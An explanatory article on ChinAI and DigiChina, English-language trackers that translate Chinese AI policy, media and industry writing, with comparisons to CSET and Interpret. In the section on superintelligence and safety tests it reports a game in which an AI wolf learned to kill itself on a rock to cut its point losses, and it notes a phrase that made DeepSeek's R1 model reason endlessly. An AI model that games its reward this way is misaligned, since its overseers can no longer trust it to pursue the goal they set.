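# ChinAI and DigiChina: two English-language trackers of Chinese AI policy

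## The language gap and the origins of DigiChina and ChinAI

ChinAI and DigiChina translate Chinese writing on artificial intelligence (AI) into English and explain it. DigiChina is a network of specialists that began in 2017, was hosted by the Washington think tank New America and now works from Stanford University. It mainly covers the laws, regulations, plans, standards and leaders' speeches that Chinese party and state bodies issue. ChinAI is a newsletter that the political scientist Jeffrey Ding has written since 2018, and much of what he translates comes from Chinese journalists, companies and academics. Both trackers address a language gap that existed before either of them began.

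### The language gap

News about AI spreads much faster from English into Chinese than from Chinese into English. Ding (2019) wrote in *What I learned from a year of translating Chinese articles about AI* that when the laboratories DeepMind or OpenAI announced a breakthrough, or the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li published an opinion piece on human-centred AI, Chinese outlets translated and analysed it within a day or two. He attributed this speed to fierce competition among Chinese science and technology media, some of which he thought were outpacing their Western counterparts in content and scale.

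Little Chinese research reached English-language readers, largely because few Western researchers can read Chinese. In an *MIT Technology Review* article excerpted in The China Project's *Hype and reality in Chinese artificial intelligence* (2019), Ding wrote that most Chinese researchers can read English and that nearly all major Western research is immediately translated into Chinese, "but the reverse is not true". TechNode, a news site on Chinese technology, noted in the same month that Andrew Ng, former chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, had made the same point years earlier. In McKinsey Global Institute's *Forward Thinking on China and artificial intelligence with Jeffrey Ding*, a podcast from about early 2021, the host Michael Chui said that many Chinese developers read and help write English-language papers, while very few Western practitioners can keep up with what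 is published in Chinese. His co-host compared this to a one-way mirror.

These accounts are testimony rather than measurements, and Ding had a newsletter to promote. Still, they agree, and the gap is easy to explain, since Chinese engineers need English to follow the research literature and American engineers have had no comparable reason to learn Chinese.

In Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Q&A with Graham Webster of the Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance*, DigiChina's editor said that a great deal of what the Chinese government thinks and plans is public "if you happen to read Chinese", although the political system is often opaque. He was responding to a claim he had heard in Washington, where it is a common assumption, that Chinese technology policy is "all a secret". Maya Wang, who investigates surveillance for Human Rights Watch, also relied on public sources. She told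 Costigan (2020), in *Four Specialists Describe Their Diverse Approaches to China’s AI Development*, that she used government documents and the social media accounts of police forces and technology companies, and that officials put a lot of this material online. Translation can make published material like this available to English readers, but it can't reveal the closed deliberations behind a policy.

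Ding argued that Western observers consistently overestimated Chinese AI, partly because few of them looked at what Chinese companies were doing at the technical level. His example was Tencent, the company behind the messaging app WeChat. According to headlines in 2018, China's technology giants were outspending Silicon Valley on AI. But Li Guofei, a well-known figure among Chinese investors, drew on interviews with Tencent insiders for a Chinese-language essay that described serious weaknesses. He wrote that separate departments held the company's customer data as if it were their private property, its algorithms profiled users imprecisely, and very few engineers worked full time on improving them. One essay about one company cannot establish how strong Chinese AI was, but people who read only English would not have come across this kind of evidence.

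The second error Ding identified was the belief that Chinese people do not care about privacy, which he called dehumanising. Chinese companies were then fighting in public over alleged misuse of user data, and a Chinese research centre had assessed the privacy policies of 1,550 websites and apps. The language gap could therefore make Chinese industry look stronger than it was and Chinese public debate look emptier.

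### The 2017 plan and the start of DigiChina

The shortage of translators became obvious after 20 July 2017, when China's State Council, the country's cabinet, released the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (AIDP). Its goals were for China to keep pace with the world's advanced level of AI by 2020, achieve major breakthroughs in basic theory by 2025, and become "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030 (Creemers, Webster and colleagues, 2017, *Full Translation*). The core AI industry was to grow from more than 150 billion yuan in 2020 to more than 1 trillion yuan in 2030. The plan drew attention from governments and markets around the world (DigiChina, *AI Policy and China*), but most of the people in them could not read it.

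They also needed help judging it. Creemers, Triolo and colleagues (2017) wrote in *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, the analysis that the translators published beside their English text, that investors, policymakers and even engineers might well wonder which parts were hype and which were the real agenda. Rogier Creemers, a specialist on Chinese technology law at the Leiden Asia Centre in the Netherlands, compared the plan to a list of wishes for Santa, with little indication of how China would achieve them beyond spending money. He thought some of its phrases were there only to soothe parts of a bureaucracy that has to reach consensus. He also warned against dismissing the plan, since drafting one takes real political capital and considerable resources follow. Even with a perfect translation, a foreigner who did not know how Chinese ministries bargain would have had trouble telling which parts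 were serious policy.

Danit Gal, a researcher on AI ethics in East Asia, told Costigan more than two years later that people still read the AIDP as proof that China wanted to control the world. She said the Chinese researchers she had met did not see it that way.

The group that translated the plan had no institution of its own. Its members were Creemers; Webster, then at Yale Law School's Paul Tsai China Center; Paul Triolo of the consultancy Eurasia Group; and Elsa Kania, an analyst of Chinese military technology. John Costello, a fellow in New America's Cybersecurity Initiative, commented on the draft. Webster told the Stanford Cyber Policy Center that people at think tanks, consultancies and universities had wanted to explain Chinese laws and bureaucratic language to those without the training to read them. They worked informally at first and then approached New America, which took the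 project into its Cybersecurity Initiative. Webster says he was "roped into" the effort while at Yale, and he names Creemers as one of its cofounders. Stanford's biography of Webster calls Webster a cofounder too.

The project stayed loosely organised for some time. *China's Cybersecurity Law One Year On*, a paper from around the end of 2017 by Triolo, Sacks and two colleagues, lists affiliations with Eurasia Group, the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, Yale and Leiden. Three of the four authors also listed New America. DigiChina relied on volunteer translators and, according to New America, had published work by 12 scholars from 10 organisations by June 2018.

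That month, the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Initiative gave DigiChina $250,000 to enlarge the archive of translated documents, which researchers, journalists and commentators could use for free. The MIT Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center ran the initiative together as a research effort and philanthropic fund. The initiative's director, Tim Hwang, wrote in *AI Initiative Supporting Project to Translate and Contextualize Chinese AI Policy* that international discussion of China's AI policy frequently took place "in a vacuum" and could not become productive until people had access to what the Chinese government and others had published.

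The Ford Foundation followed with $350,000 in core support from July 2020 to June 2022. Webster said at the time that the grant would "keep the lights on" while DigiChina built an open database of documents in both languages, and that the project would need to raise more money to hire more editors. By then, more than 40 people had contributed, and the project had published more than 80 translations and analyses. DigiChina still names Ford as the source of its major funding.

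### The move to Stanford

Accounts of when DigiChina moved to Stanford differ, mainly because the move took more than two years. The move began on 6 June 2019, when New America (2019) and Stanford announced that DigiChina would become a joint effort with Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance (GTG). That programme opened the same day as part of the university's new Cyber Policy Center. Ian Wallace, director of New America's Cybersecurity Initiative, said the project needed a university partner to reach its potential. The partnership with the Leiden Asia Centre continued.

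For nearly two years after that, DigiChina belonged to both institutions. From March 2021 it published all its new work at Stanford, and in October 2021 it republished all its work since 2017 there, according to New America's *Visit digichina.stanford.edu for new and updated DigiChina publications* (2021). Any later corrections appear only in the Stanford versions, so they are the better versions to cite for early translations. A biography that describes Webster as "bringing DigiChina to Stanford in 2019" is referring to the start of the partnership, while writers who date the move to 2021 are referring to its end.

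DigiChina's place within Stanford, or at least the university's description of it, has also changed. DigiChina remains a project of the Stanford Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance (GTG), which belongs to the Freeman Spogli Institute for International Studies. One Stanford biography of Webster still places DigiChina at the Cyber Policy Center. In late 2026, however, GTG's page was on the website of the Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), another part of the institute, and listed DigiChina as a project that Webster leads. Webster's biography on the same site, *Graham Webster*, matches this listing.

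### Jeffrey Ding and ChinAI

ChinAI grew out of an internship. Ding was born in Shanghai and moved to Iowa City at three, when his parents came to the University of Iowa for graduate school. They sent him to Chinese classes for three hours every weekend, and he later majored in Chinese at the same university. He then went to Oxford on a Rhodes Scholarship for a master's degree in international relations. He told the McKinsey Global Institute that a new AI governance centre there was looking for interns and preferred applicants who knew Chinese, so he applied.

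The centre assigned Ding a report on China's AI development. The Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research institute that the centre was then part of, published it in March 2018 as *Deciphering China's AI Dream*. During his research, Ding kept finding Chinese texts that few Western analysts had digested. One was a 500-page book on China's AI strategy by Tencent and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry. He began translating chapters and emailing them to colleagues. His colleagues liked them, and the emails became weekly and then turned into a newsletter.

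ChinAI began without a grant or partner institution and has changed little since. In the fourteenth issue, *The Bostrom of China?*, Ding introduced himself as a graduate student and the China lead of the Future of Humanity Institute's Governance of AI Program. He described the newsletter as his weekly translations of Chinese thinkers on AI policy and strategy, and asked readers to share the link "if you think this stuff is cool". The tenth issue dates from May 2018, so the first came out around March if he published weekly. He had reached issue 48 by April 2019.

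Ding kept writing the newsletter as he moved between universities. He stayed at Oxford for a doctorate in international relations and by early 2021 was also a predoctoral fellow at Stanford's CISAC, working remotely from his parents' house in Iowa City. He then held a postdoctoral fellowship at CISAC, sponsored by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence. He is now an assistant professor of political science at George Washington University, and the university's page *Jeffrey Ding* lists more than 12,000 subscribers for ChinAI. Readers who can afford to pay may choose to, and everyone receives the same content. Ding marked "Year 8 of ChinAI" in April 2026 with issue 353, and issue 365 came out that July.

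The think tank MacroPolo also used the name "ChinAI" for a series of interactive web pages on China's AI industry, separate from Ding's newsletter. It planned to expand the series at some point after early 2018. MacroPolo's *Intro* divides the subject into data, talent, companies and the government's plan, and likens them to the fuel, scientists, manufacturers and policy environment of a rocket industry. The series was a guided explanation for newcomers and did not include weekly translations.

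### Whose writing to read

Ding also contributed to DigiChina and did not see himself as its rival. He told Costigan that at Oxford he had noticed a "huge gap in translating documents", that DigiChina was trying to fill it, and that the gap extended to informal analysis. Both projects start from the conviction that outsiders should read what Chinese people write in Chinese, but they have mostly chosen different writers, a difference reflected in Ding's remark about informal analysis.

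The argument for starting with the state is that it makes the rules and directs much of the money. Ministries and local officials had to act on the AIDP, whatever Chinese engineers thought of it. Ding instead thinks that on many questions the people with the most insight are Chinese people sharing it in their own language. He looks for them well beyond government, in the traditional press and in small self-published outlets.

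DigiChina's own founders offer some support for his bet. In their 2017 analysis of the AIDP, Triolo and Webster doubted that government scientists and planners would actually lead China's AI development, because private companies were building up the crucial data and could pay for the best people. If they were right, the official plan is a poor guide to what those companies will build. But Li's essay on Tencent, though it drew on inside knowledge, bound nobody and committed no public money.

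## Translating official texts in full: DigiChina and CSET

Graham Webster claims that much of Chinese technology policy is public. This is plausible for a practical reason. The state has to publish much of what it intends so that companies selling chatbots know what the regulator wants and city officials can draft local AI plans that fit Beijing's goals.

Webster told the Stanford Cyber Policy Center that effective policy would depend on getting beyond caricatures such as an "AI arms race", "cyber authoritarianism" or "decoupling". He granted that these phrases were useful in debate but said they tend to prejudge how a huge number of separate developments will turn out. Someone who already believes in an arms race can read any new Chinese plan as a move in it, and a short news summary will rarely change that person's mind. A full translation lets people who disagree check the same text. Webster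 hoped that researchers would use DigiChina's work "regardless of their approaches or ideologies".

### The AIDP in English

DigiChina's four translators published their English version of the AIDP on 1 August 2017, twelve days after the State Council released the plan. They put square brackets around words they had added, such as a missing subject, so that readers could see what was not in the Chinese.

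The plan is a fair test of Webster's argument because it contains material for almost every view of China. In the version by Creemers and colleagues, the drafters call AI "a new focus of international competition" and want civilian and military research to support each other, much as someone who believes in an arms race would expect. They also want AI to "grasp group cognition and psychological changes in a timely manner" for the sake of social stability, which gives some support to talk of cyber authoritarianism. But they write about pensions, medical care, pollution and the courts as well, and they concede that China lacks major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and has far too few leading researchers. The full text makes the caricatures look very incomplete, though it doesn't refute them.

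The translators disagreed about the text they had translated, and Creemers and colleagues published their differing views alongside it. Rogier Creemers placed the plan in a tradition of central planning in which Chinese leaders identify a "dominant contradiction" for their age and derive smaller problems from it. He compared this to a pyramid of champagne glasses filling from the top. The contradiction at the time was between the nation's material needs and its lagging productivity. Creemers therefore thought the plan dealt mainly with domestic problems, such as the cost of healthcare in an ageing country, and that it was a mistake to see it as a ploy for world domination. He also thought the AIDP had too many objectives to be a moonshot, which has a single clear one.

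Elsa Kania took the plan's ambitions more seriously. She thought the agenda was too detailed and well funded to be only rhetoric, and that China might lead the AI revolution, "potentially surpassing the United States in the process". She also gave the most attention to military uses, including helping commanders make decisions.

Paul Triolo and Webster asked who stood to gain from the plan. They concluded that the Ministry of Science and Technology, whose influence was waning, had driven it and had linked AI to almost every other notable science programme. The plan provided for a new AI office inside the ministry and gave the lead on AI law to a group concerned with science reform. That group sometimes competed with the one above the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of online content and data. Triolo and Webster nevertheless called the attention to law and ethics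 "uncommonly foresighted".

Their interest in bureaucratic rivalry proved justified in 2023, when the CAC issued China's draft rules for generative AI. A reader relying only on the plan's wording would have been watching the wrong part of the government. DigiChina later wrote, in introducing a collection of articles, that even the plan's drafters might admit their 2030 targets were educated guesses.

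Readers also found problems in the English. On the discussion site LessWrong, under a link to the analysis by Creemers and colleagues, the computer scientist Wei Dai pointed out that Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both "safety" and "security". He complained that the translators had always chosen "security" in the passage on supervising AI, without working out which meaning fitted. In his own translation, the passage calls for "an AI safety supervision and evaluation system". The two versions would lead a reader to different conclusions about whether Chinese planners worry about AI systems going wrong or only about protecting state secrets.

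The mistake was limited to that passage, since elsewhere in the document the translators wrote of "safety risks" and "safe, reliable, and controllable" AI. Another phrase, "robot alienation", is harder to judge. Dai noted that Chinese writers usually use the word for "alienation" in Marx's sense, but he guessed that the drafters might have meant robots developing values unlike ours. A second commenter passed on a friend's suggestion that it referred to people losing their jobs to robots. The disputed wording was still there when Webster added a note to the translation in October 2018, in which he wrote that the only changes were to a contact address and to the plan's English title, which became "New Generation" instead of "Next Generation".

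### DigiChina's reference library

A single translation goes out of date quickly, especially when a law goes through several drafts. DigiChina therefore makes topic guides, each of which gathers everything it has published on one subject. Its guide to the Personal Information Protection Law, China's main privacy law, links to translations and commentary from throughout the legislative process, so readers can see what changed. DigiChina compiled the guide just before the law took effect.

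A lexicon entry explains how Chinese writers use a term. DigiChina wrote one on "agentic AI" (systems that go beyond conversation and take actions for a user) after the Chinese-linked agent Manus appeared in March 2025. Such entries help with terms like *anquan*, which no single English word translates adequately.

For its forums, DigiChina asks several specialists to comment on the same document. It held one in August 2023 on Chinese experts' proposal for a national AI law, and another in 2025 on a speech by Xi Jinping to the Politburo. The forums keep the best feature of the 2017 analysis, which is that readers can see informed people disagree about a text they can also read themselves.

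Some of the library is older than DigiChina. During his doctoral and postdoctoral work, Creemers compiled China Copyright and Media, a collection of Chinese legal and regulatory documents on media, intellectual property, ideology and technology, most of which he translated himself. According to DigiChina, more than 800 academic papers have cited the collection, and tens of thousands of people still visit it each year. DigiChina took over the internet-related material, labels each item with its origin and notes any edits. The original site remains online as an archive that is no longer updated, because much of its content falls outside DigiChina's subject.

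### What became of the plan

A plan does not show what anyone carried out, as Creemers conceded when he compared the AIDP to a list of wishes. A discussion of Chinese political documents in City Journal's *Parsing China* adds that "the more authoritative a document is, the more guarded its language". The most authoritative texts, from party congresses and plenums, are mostly available in English already because the party translates them, but they are also the texts in which officials are least likely to write plainly.

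In an early DigiChina follow-up on the AIDP, published in February 2018, Triolo and Goodrich (2018) called the plan's release one of the most significant developments in AI of the previous year. DigiChina followed up more fully in October 2019 with *AI Policy and China*, a special report with contributions from 14 specialists.

In DigiChina's article on chips and software, *Can China Grow Its Own AI Tech Base?* (2019), Lorand Laskai and Helen Toner found that Chinese developers depended heavily on two American software frameworks, Google's TensorFlow and Facebook's PyTorch, which spare programmers from writing the underlying mathematics themselves. Baidu's alternative, PaddlePaddle, trailed both by a factor of three to ten on various measures of activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. PaddlePaddle's official account was the only user to defend it in one discussion on the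 Chinese question-and-answer site Zhihu.

Chinese developers also depended on foreign hardware. Chinese AI chips mostly ran finished models, so training new models required graphics processors, mainly from the American company Nvidia. The Chinese company SenseTime had 14,000 such processors in its supercomputing centre. Horizon Robotics, often billed as the "Intel of China", had built its main processor design on top of an Intel product.

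Laskai and Toner disagreed with the investor Kai-Fu Lee, who thought this dependence did not matter because the great breakthrough had already happened and the remaining work was to apply it. They pointed out that recent advances in image generation and language had come from laboratories doing fundamental research. Many Chinese experts had also begun to worry about the dependence after the United States cut the telecommunications company ZTE off from American suppliers in 2018. Laskai and Toner suspected that American policy might be the decisive factor, since Chinese researchers would have good reason to build their own platforms if the United States closed off its own. Huawei had just announced its first chip for training AI and its own software framework.

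This is a good answer to the objection, but Laskai and Toner based it mainly on unofficial sources. They relied on a technology blogger, a Zhihu thread, market research and a WeChat channel whose author called American open-source frameworks "traps". They also used a speech to China's legislature. To find out how the state's plan was going, DigiChina's writers had to read the kind of material that Jeffrey Ding translates in ChinAI.

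Official documents were more useful for tracing how local governments carried out the plan. The AIDP called for "AI industry clusters", and Thomas Lehmann's *AI Politics Is Local* (DigiChina, 2020) used Beijing as its example. In November 2018 the science ministry and the city government announced a joint action plan and founded the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. The national plan's call for clusters had led to a new institution within about sixteen months, although its founding alone could not show whether the cluster would succeed.

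Benjamin Larsen described how the government had recruited companies to a "national AI team", giving them special roles and expecting them to serve as platforms for others in return. Karman Lucero was more pessimistic, arguing that government plans, combined with political tightening, had become a barrier to governing AI. According to DigiChina's guide to the report, other contributors covered Chinese researchers' debate over state-led and market-driven development, and the gap between hype and daily work in the industry. The articles make a strong case against treating the AIDP as either finished or empty.

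DigiChina did not keep up this effort. It began releasing a second special report in February 2020 and listed two articles from that year, one on the shortage of trained workers for automation and the other on the push for self-reliance. A note at the end of the page says that more will follow.

### From translation to analysis

DigiChina has since published less and moved towards analysis. Its newsletter archive lists ten issues from January 2023 to May 2025, with six in 2023 and two each in 2024 and 2025. Only one had a headline announcing a translation, of the draft rules on generative AI. The others covered questions such as whether Beijing's crackdown on technology companies was over and what China's new AI safety institute was for. The lexicon entry on agentic AI and a policy brief from December 2025 bring the total to about a dozen prominent pieces in three years, though the newsletter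 may not include everything DigiChina posts.

The December brief, which DigiChina produced with Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, is an analysis rather than a translation. According to DigiChina's announcement, it profiles four families of Chinese open-weight models, meaning models whose trained parameters anyone can download. In *Beyond DeepSeek*, Meinhardt and Nong (2025) judged that government support had contributed substantially to the models' success but was not the only cause, and that this support might not continue. They also doubted whether the companies' business strategies would last. They advised policymakers to study in detail how people use the models. In June 2026 the brief was still the newest item on DigiChina's home page.

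The shift may partly reflect the arrival of other translators. Almost nobody was translating these documents into English when DigiChina began, but by 2023 an organisation with a much larger output was doing so.

### CSET's catalogue

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which opened at Georgetown University in 2019, translates Chinese documents as an ongoing service. Contractors translate the documents, and staff member Ben Murphy edits the translations and adds notes where the Chinese needs explaining. CSET adds each finished translation to a numbered catalogue. Its analysts also write reports, but a translation can be included in the catalogue without an accompanying report.

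Murphy took the job after 14 years at the Central Intelligence Agency, where he had been a linguist, analyst, instructor and translation manager, according to his CSET staff profile, *Ben Murphy*. He also maintains the public *CSET-ETO Chinese Technical Glossary*, which lists Chinese terms beside their English translations and which anyone can download as a spreadsheet. A shared glossary matters more to CSET than to DigiChina because several CSET contractors have to produce consistent English across hundreds of documents.

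CSET counted more than 500 translations in the *Letter from the Executive Director* for its 2023 annual report, and it added "dozens" in 2024, according to its *2024 Annual Report* (2025). They include China's Five-Year Plan for 2021 to 2025, the export restrictions that threatened to complicate a sale of TikTok, a Beijing city plan for AI, and the annual budget of the Chinese Academy of Engineering. A researcher tracing public money may need that budget, though few newsletter readers would ask for it. People can use a public form to request documents they can't find in the catalogue.

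Translated white papers are another strength. Chinese think tanks and companies publish these long reports to inform policy. CSET (2023) listed full translations of seven white papers on the AI industry, most by institutes under the industry ministry. One from 2021, on "trustworthy" AI, recommended insurance for AI products and a cautious approach to research on artificial general intelligence. The recommendations were not binding, but they show what advice was reaching officials.

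The main drawback of CSET's method is the time it takes. DigiChina took twelve days to translate the AIDP and about one day to translate the draft generative AI rules of April 2023. CSET's delays vary greatly, according to the dates it gives for its translations.

| Document | Published in Chinese | CSET translation | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private think tank's report on the AI industry | 8 October 2019 | 18 December 2019 | about 10 weeks |
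| White paper on trustworthy AI | 9 July 2021 | 25 August 2021 | about 7 weeks |
| White paper on AI software frameworks | 26 February 2022 | 6 June 2023 | 15 months |
| Technical document on security requirements for generative AI | 29 February 2024 | 4 April 2024 | 5 weeks |
| Draft standard on training data for generative AI | 3 April 2024 | 7 November 2025 | 19 months |

The five-week translation covered a document that immediately affected companies. It named more than 30 risks that they had to control in their training data and their models' answers. Some were familiar abroad, such as algorithmic bias and copyright infringement, while others concerned how a chatbot should answer questions about China's political system. CSET (2025) also identified a new clause that required companies to assess the security of their hardware and software supply chains, which it could find only by comparing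 the full text with that of a draft from the previous October.

The nineteen-month delay looks worse because China had finalised the training-data standard in April 2025, about seven months before CSET published its translation of the draft. But in December 2025 CSET still could not find a public copy of the final text, so the draft remained the best available evidence of what the standard required. CSET observed that China's standards body now often withholds the full text of new generative AI standards for months. Webster's premise that the important documents are public is therefore weaker for these standards than it was for the AIDP. CSET also doubted that companies rushing to release new models would follow the standards closely.

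CSET does not present itself as a replacement for the other trackers. Its data project, the Emerging Technology Observatory, built Scout, a tool for finding Chinese technology news. The Observatory's *Introducing Scout* credits ChinAI, DigiChina, the newsletter ChinaTalk and CSET's own translators with reducing the risk that English readers will miss developments or fall for hype.

### Interpret: China and the Hugging Face index

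The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, started *Interpret* in February 2022 to combine translations with expert commentary. The project covers China in general, and CSIS chooses documents partly by their authors' and publishers' affiliations. In April 2024 it published four texts on AI, including a deputy minister's remarks and an article by two academics, with comments by Creemers and Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies. In *Chinese Assessments of AI*, Arcesati and Creemers both found a tension between promoting AI and controlling its risks. The two academics doubted that China could easily overtake the United States, a view readers would not learn from an official target.

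zh-ai-community's *China AI Policy* is a simpler resource, an index of 40 official documents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It runs from the AIDP to an October 2026 policy on AI and employment, and gives a plain-English summary of any document that has no translation. It translates *anquan* as "security" in the title of one 2024 document ("Basic security requirements") and as "safety" in another ("AI Safety Governance Framework").

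## Translating media, industry and scholars: ChinAI

Lorand Laskai and Helen Toner consulted a blogger, a Zhihu thread and a WeChat channel to find out whether Chinese programmers actually used Baidu's software framework. Jeffrey Ding reads this kind of material nearly every week. In the interview DigiChina published in January 2020, he told Costigan that about half of what he translated came from new science and technology outlets. These mostly publish through WeChat public accounts, which are channels inside the app where media, companies and individuals post articles. About ten of the outlets treated AI as a main subject.

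### The case for unofficial sources

Ding's premise is that Chinese people writing in Chinese often know the most about Chinese AI. This is easiest to defend on questions about how people use the technology. The State Council can publish a plan directing factories to become more intelligent, but someone has to ask the factories what they are doing. Ding told the McKinsey Global Institute about an article he had translated on Shuzhilian, a Chengdu data company he doubted any listener had heard of. The article described how cameras and machine learning could find the type, location and size of each defect in ordinary knives during manufacture. Leading Chinese companies had a defect rate of about 1 per cent, against 0.2 or 0.3 per cent for similar products in Germany, South Korea and Switzerland. Ding calls such uses "unsexy AI" and thinks they matter as much as facial recognition.

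In *The AI Wolf Refuses to Play the Game*, Ding recommended an overview by Zichen Wang of how Chinese public discussion increasingly appears first on WeChat, and sometimes only there. He recalled that he tests whether someone is informed about a Chinese topic by asking for at least five WeChat accounts they regularly follow on it. Many people who give talks on Chinese AI would probably fail this test, though it measures reading habits rather than judgement.

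Chinese media also have blind spots. Ding had translated reports on surveys of thousands of Chinese adults, a very large majority of whom opposed sharing facial data. But the privacy debate he described to McKinsey was about abuse by companies rather than by the government. His sources are therefore probably a better guide to public opinion of companies like Tencent than of state bodies like the police.

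Ding's description of the newsletter also lists government departments and think tanks among his sources, but state material makes up a smaller share of ChinAI than of DigiChina.

### Inside an issue

Issue 184, *Year 4 of ChinAI (10k readers)*, from 2022, has the usual layout. Ding began with a short note to subscribers and then gave the context of the article he had translated. Earlier that year, Yang Xi, a 38-year-old programmer, had gone viral with a short video about his negotiated resignation from a large internet company. The article used his case to discuss what it is like to be 35 at such a company.

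Next he introduced his source, Caijing ELaw, a WeChat public account on internet governance. He explained that it is affiliated with *Caijing*, a business magazine known for critical, investigative reporting. Readers abroad need this help because they cannot tell from an unfamiliar name whether they are reading a newspaper or a company's advertising.

Ding then summarised or quoted the passages he found most telling. Colleagues tease older programmers that it is time to start driving for Didi, the ride-hailing company, or delivering food for Meituan. Ran Tao, a former head of Huawei's global recruitment team, described the narrow path from mid-level to senior jobs. Xia Bingqing, an academic who had done fieldwork in the industry, compared the work to an assembly line, and Ding noted that the usual Chinese term for a big technology company also means "big factory". According to Maimai, a professional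 networking site, more than 40 per cent of employees over 35 who left these companies chose promising smaller firms, and 38.2 per cent chose to start businesses.

The AIDP had conceded that China had far too few leading AI researchers. The programmers in this article were not leading researchers, but a reader of the plan alone would hardly guess that experienced engineers felt constant pressure to leave.

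Ding put a link below the passages to his full English text, which he keeps in a shared online document. In the notice above his translation of Anne's *In the AI era, is translation already dead?* (2024), an op-ed by a translator, he calls his translations informal and unofficial, lets others share excerpts if they cite him, and warns commenters that anyone with the link can see the document. Readers can check the summary against the full article, and those who know Chinese can compare the English with the original and dispute it in a comment.

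An ordinary issue ends with "Four to Forward", a list of one "must-read" and three "should-read" links, mostly to other people's work. In issue 184, Ding used the list to share his favourite ChinAI issues of the past year, including one on memes about AI failures and one on an online group devoted to resisting dependence on technology.

### Votes, money and readers

Every two months or so, Ding lets readers choose which article he translates next. He calls these issues "Around the Horn", after an American sports discussion programme. *Around the Horn (21st episode)* previews ten articles from the previous week or so, each with a note on the source and a link to the Chinese original. Readers vote by email or in the comments, and the votes of paying subscribers "count a little more".

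That list, from around the end of August 2025, included two reports on training data by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the think tank under the industry ministry. It also included a field test of facial recognition at tourist sites and a long article about an ice factory in a heatwave. For another article, reporters interviewed twelve developers about the unglamorous side of AI start-ups. One developer's AI agent gained tens of thousands of users but fewer than ten paying subscribers.

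Paying subscribers get the weighted vote but read the same material as free subscribers. Ding compares this voluntary funding to that of the *Guardian* and Wikipedia, and some of the money goes to contributors. In 2022 he had just passed 10,000 subscribers, of whom more than 180, or about 2 per cent, paid.

The total had passed 12,000 by February 2023, according to *Jeffrey Ding Bio* (2023), a biography from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress. George Washington University's page gives the same figure, so its count is probably years out of date. An undated and presumably later biography at ChinaFile, an online magazine about China, gives more than 14,000. Ding has also continued to publish almost weekly, with issue 361 at the start of June 2026 and issue 372 on 24 August.

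### From superintelligence to safety tests

In 2018 Ding devoted all of issue 14 to an essay by Zhao Tingyang, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institution. Zhao treated superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, as an existential risk, and proposed conditions for surviving it. Energy would have to be practically unlimited, so that humans and machines need not compete for it. Engineers would have to build a kind of bomb into each AI system to destroy it if it tried to modify its own programming. The world would also need a new politics, which Zhao based on his idea of *tianxia*, or "all under heaven".

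The AIDP had called for "safe, reliable, and controllable" AI a year earlier. Zhao described what might go wrong in more detail than a plan has room for. Ding used his essay to attack the "fiction" that nobody in China discussed AI ethics, though it is not evidence that officials shared Zhao's fears.

Issue 148, from 2021, reached a much less scholarly audience. Researchers had built a simulated game in which an AI-controlled wolf gained 10 points for catching a sheep, lost 1 for running into a rock, and lost 0.1 for every second it took. A failed chase of more than ten seconds therefore lost the wolf more points than hitting a rock immediately. After 20,000 rounds of training, the wolf still rarely caught a sheep and had learned to lose fewer points by killing itself on a rock. One of the designers blamed too little training, and with more rounds the wolf learned to catch the sheep.

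On the social network Weibo, many people recognised themselves in the wolf. One wrote that the wolves were temporary workers, the seconds were their youth, and the sheep was the promotion they would never get. Others questioned the design of the rewards, and a Zhihu thread collected 28 cases of AI systems behaving in unexpected ways. Ding wrote that when people asked whether the Chinese talk about technical AI safety, he could now easily answer that they do and that it had gone viral. He rather overstated the case, because many of the posts were about burnout, and at least one of the Zhihu examples also appeared on the blog of Luke Muehlhauser, an American writer on AI risk. The episode is better evidence that young Chinese workers were tired than that worry about AI was widespread, though an official text would have conveyed neither.

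Other issues translate documents from state institutes. In issue 159, Ding translated CAICT's 2021 white paper on computing power, remarking that an informative white paper "will always find a home here". The Hindu, an Indian newspaper, used his translation to report that China had 135 exaflops of computing power, up 55 per cent in a year and second only to the United States. (An exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second, or the combined power of roughly two million laptops.) The white paper estimated existing computing power and compared provinces, whereas a plan sets targets. The total should be read with care because, according to the note to CSET's *White Paper on China’s Computing Power Development Index* (2021), a separate translation, the general-purpose figure counts only servers, not personal computers or phones.

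A national total also shows little about which chips are in use. In *China's Compute Year in Review*, an issue from early 2026, Ding drew on a Chinese chronicle of the computing industry for that detail. According to the chronicle, newer chipmakers such as Moore Threads were targeting Nvidia's 4090, a chip for running finished models, rather than its most advanced products.

ChinAI turned to CAICT's work again in March 2026. Readers had voted for CAICT's announcement of a new round of safety tests, but the announcement gave few details, so *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (Ding, 2026) translated CAICT's research report from November 2025. In July 2025, CAICT had rated 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu on how safely they handled computer code. It called the risk "controllable" for one model, low for three, medium for nine and high for two. Peking University researchers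 had also found that a harmless phrase about the distance between two paths in a tree could make DeepSeek's R1 model reason endlessly.

The security requirements that CSET translated list risks that companies must control. CAICT's tests give some idea of how far Chinese models fall short, although it withheld the names behind most of its results. Ding translates *anquan* in the report's title as "safety/security". This avoids the mistake that Wei Dai found in the English AIDP, but readers must work out which meaning fits.

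### One person's selection

A one-person newsletter reflects what its writer happens to find and like. Ding, for example, had never heard of Zhao until a friend passed on Zhao's essay.

Ding's own views can also influence what he translates. He argues in his academic work that China has a "diffusion deficit", meaning it is poor at spreading AI through its economy. For an August 2026 issue, *China's Overhyped Embodied AI Sector*, Ding (2026) chose an investigation by the Chinese outlet *LatePost* into the hype around robotics companies. He dedicated the issue to the man in every audience who responds to his thesis by pointing to China's robots. The investigation may well be right, and Ding was open about his motive, but he chose evidence that supported his own argument.

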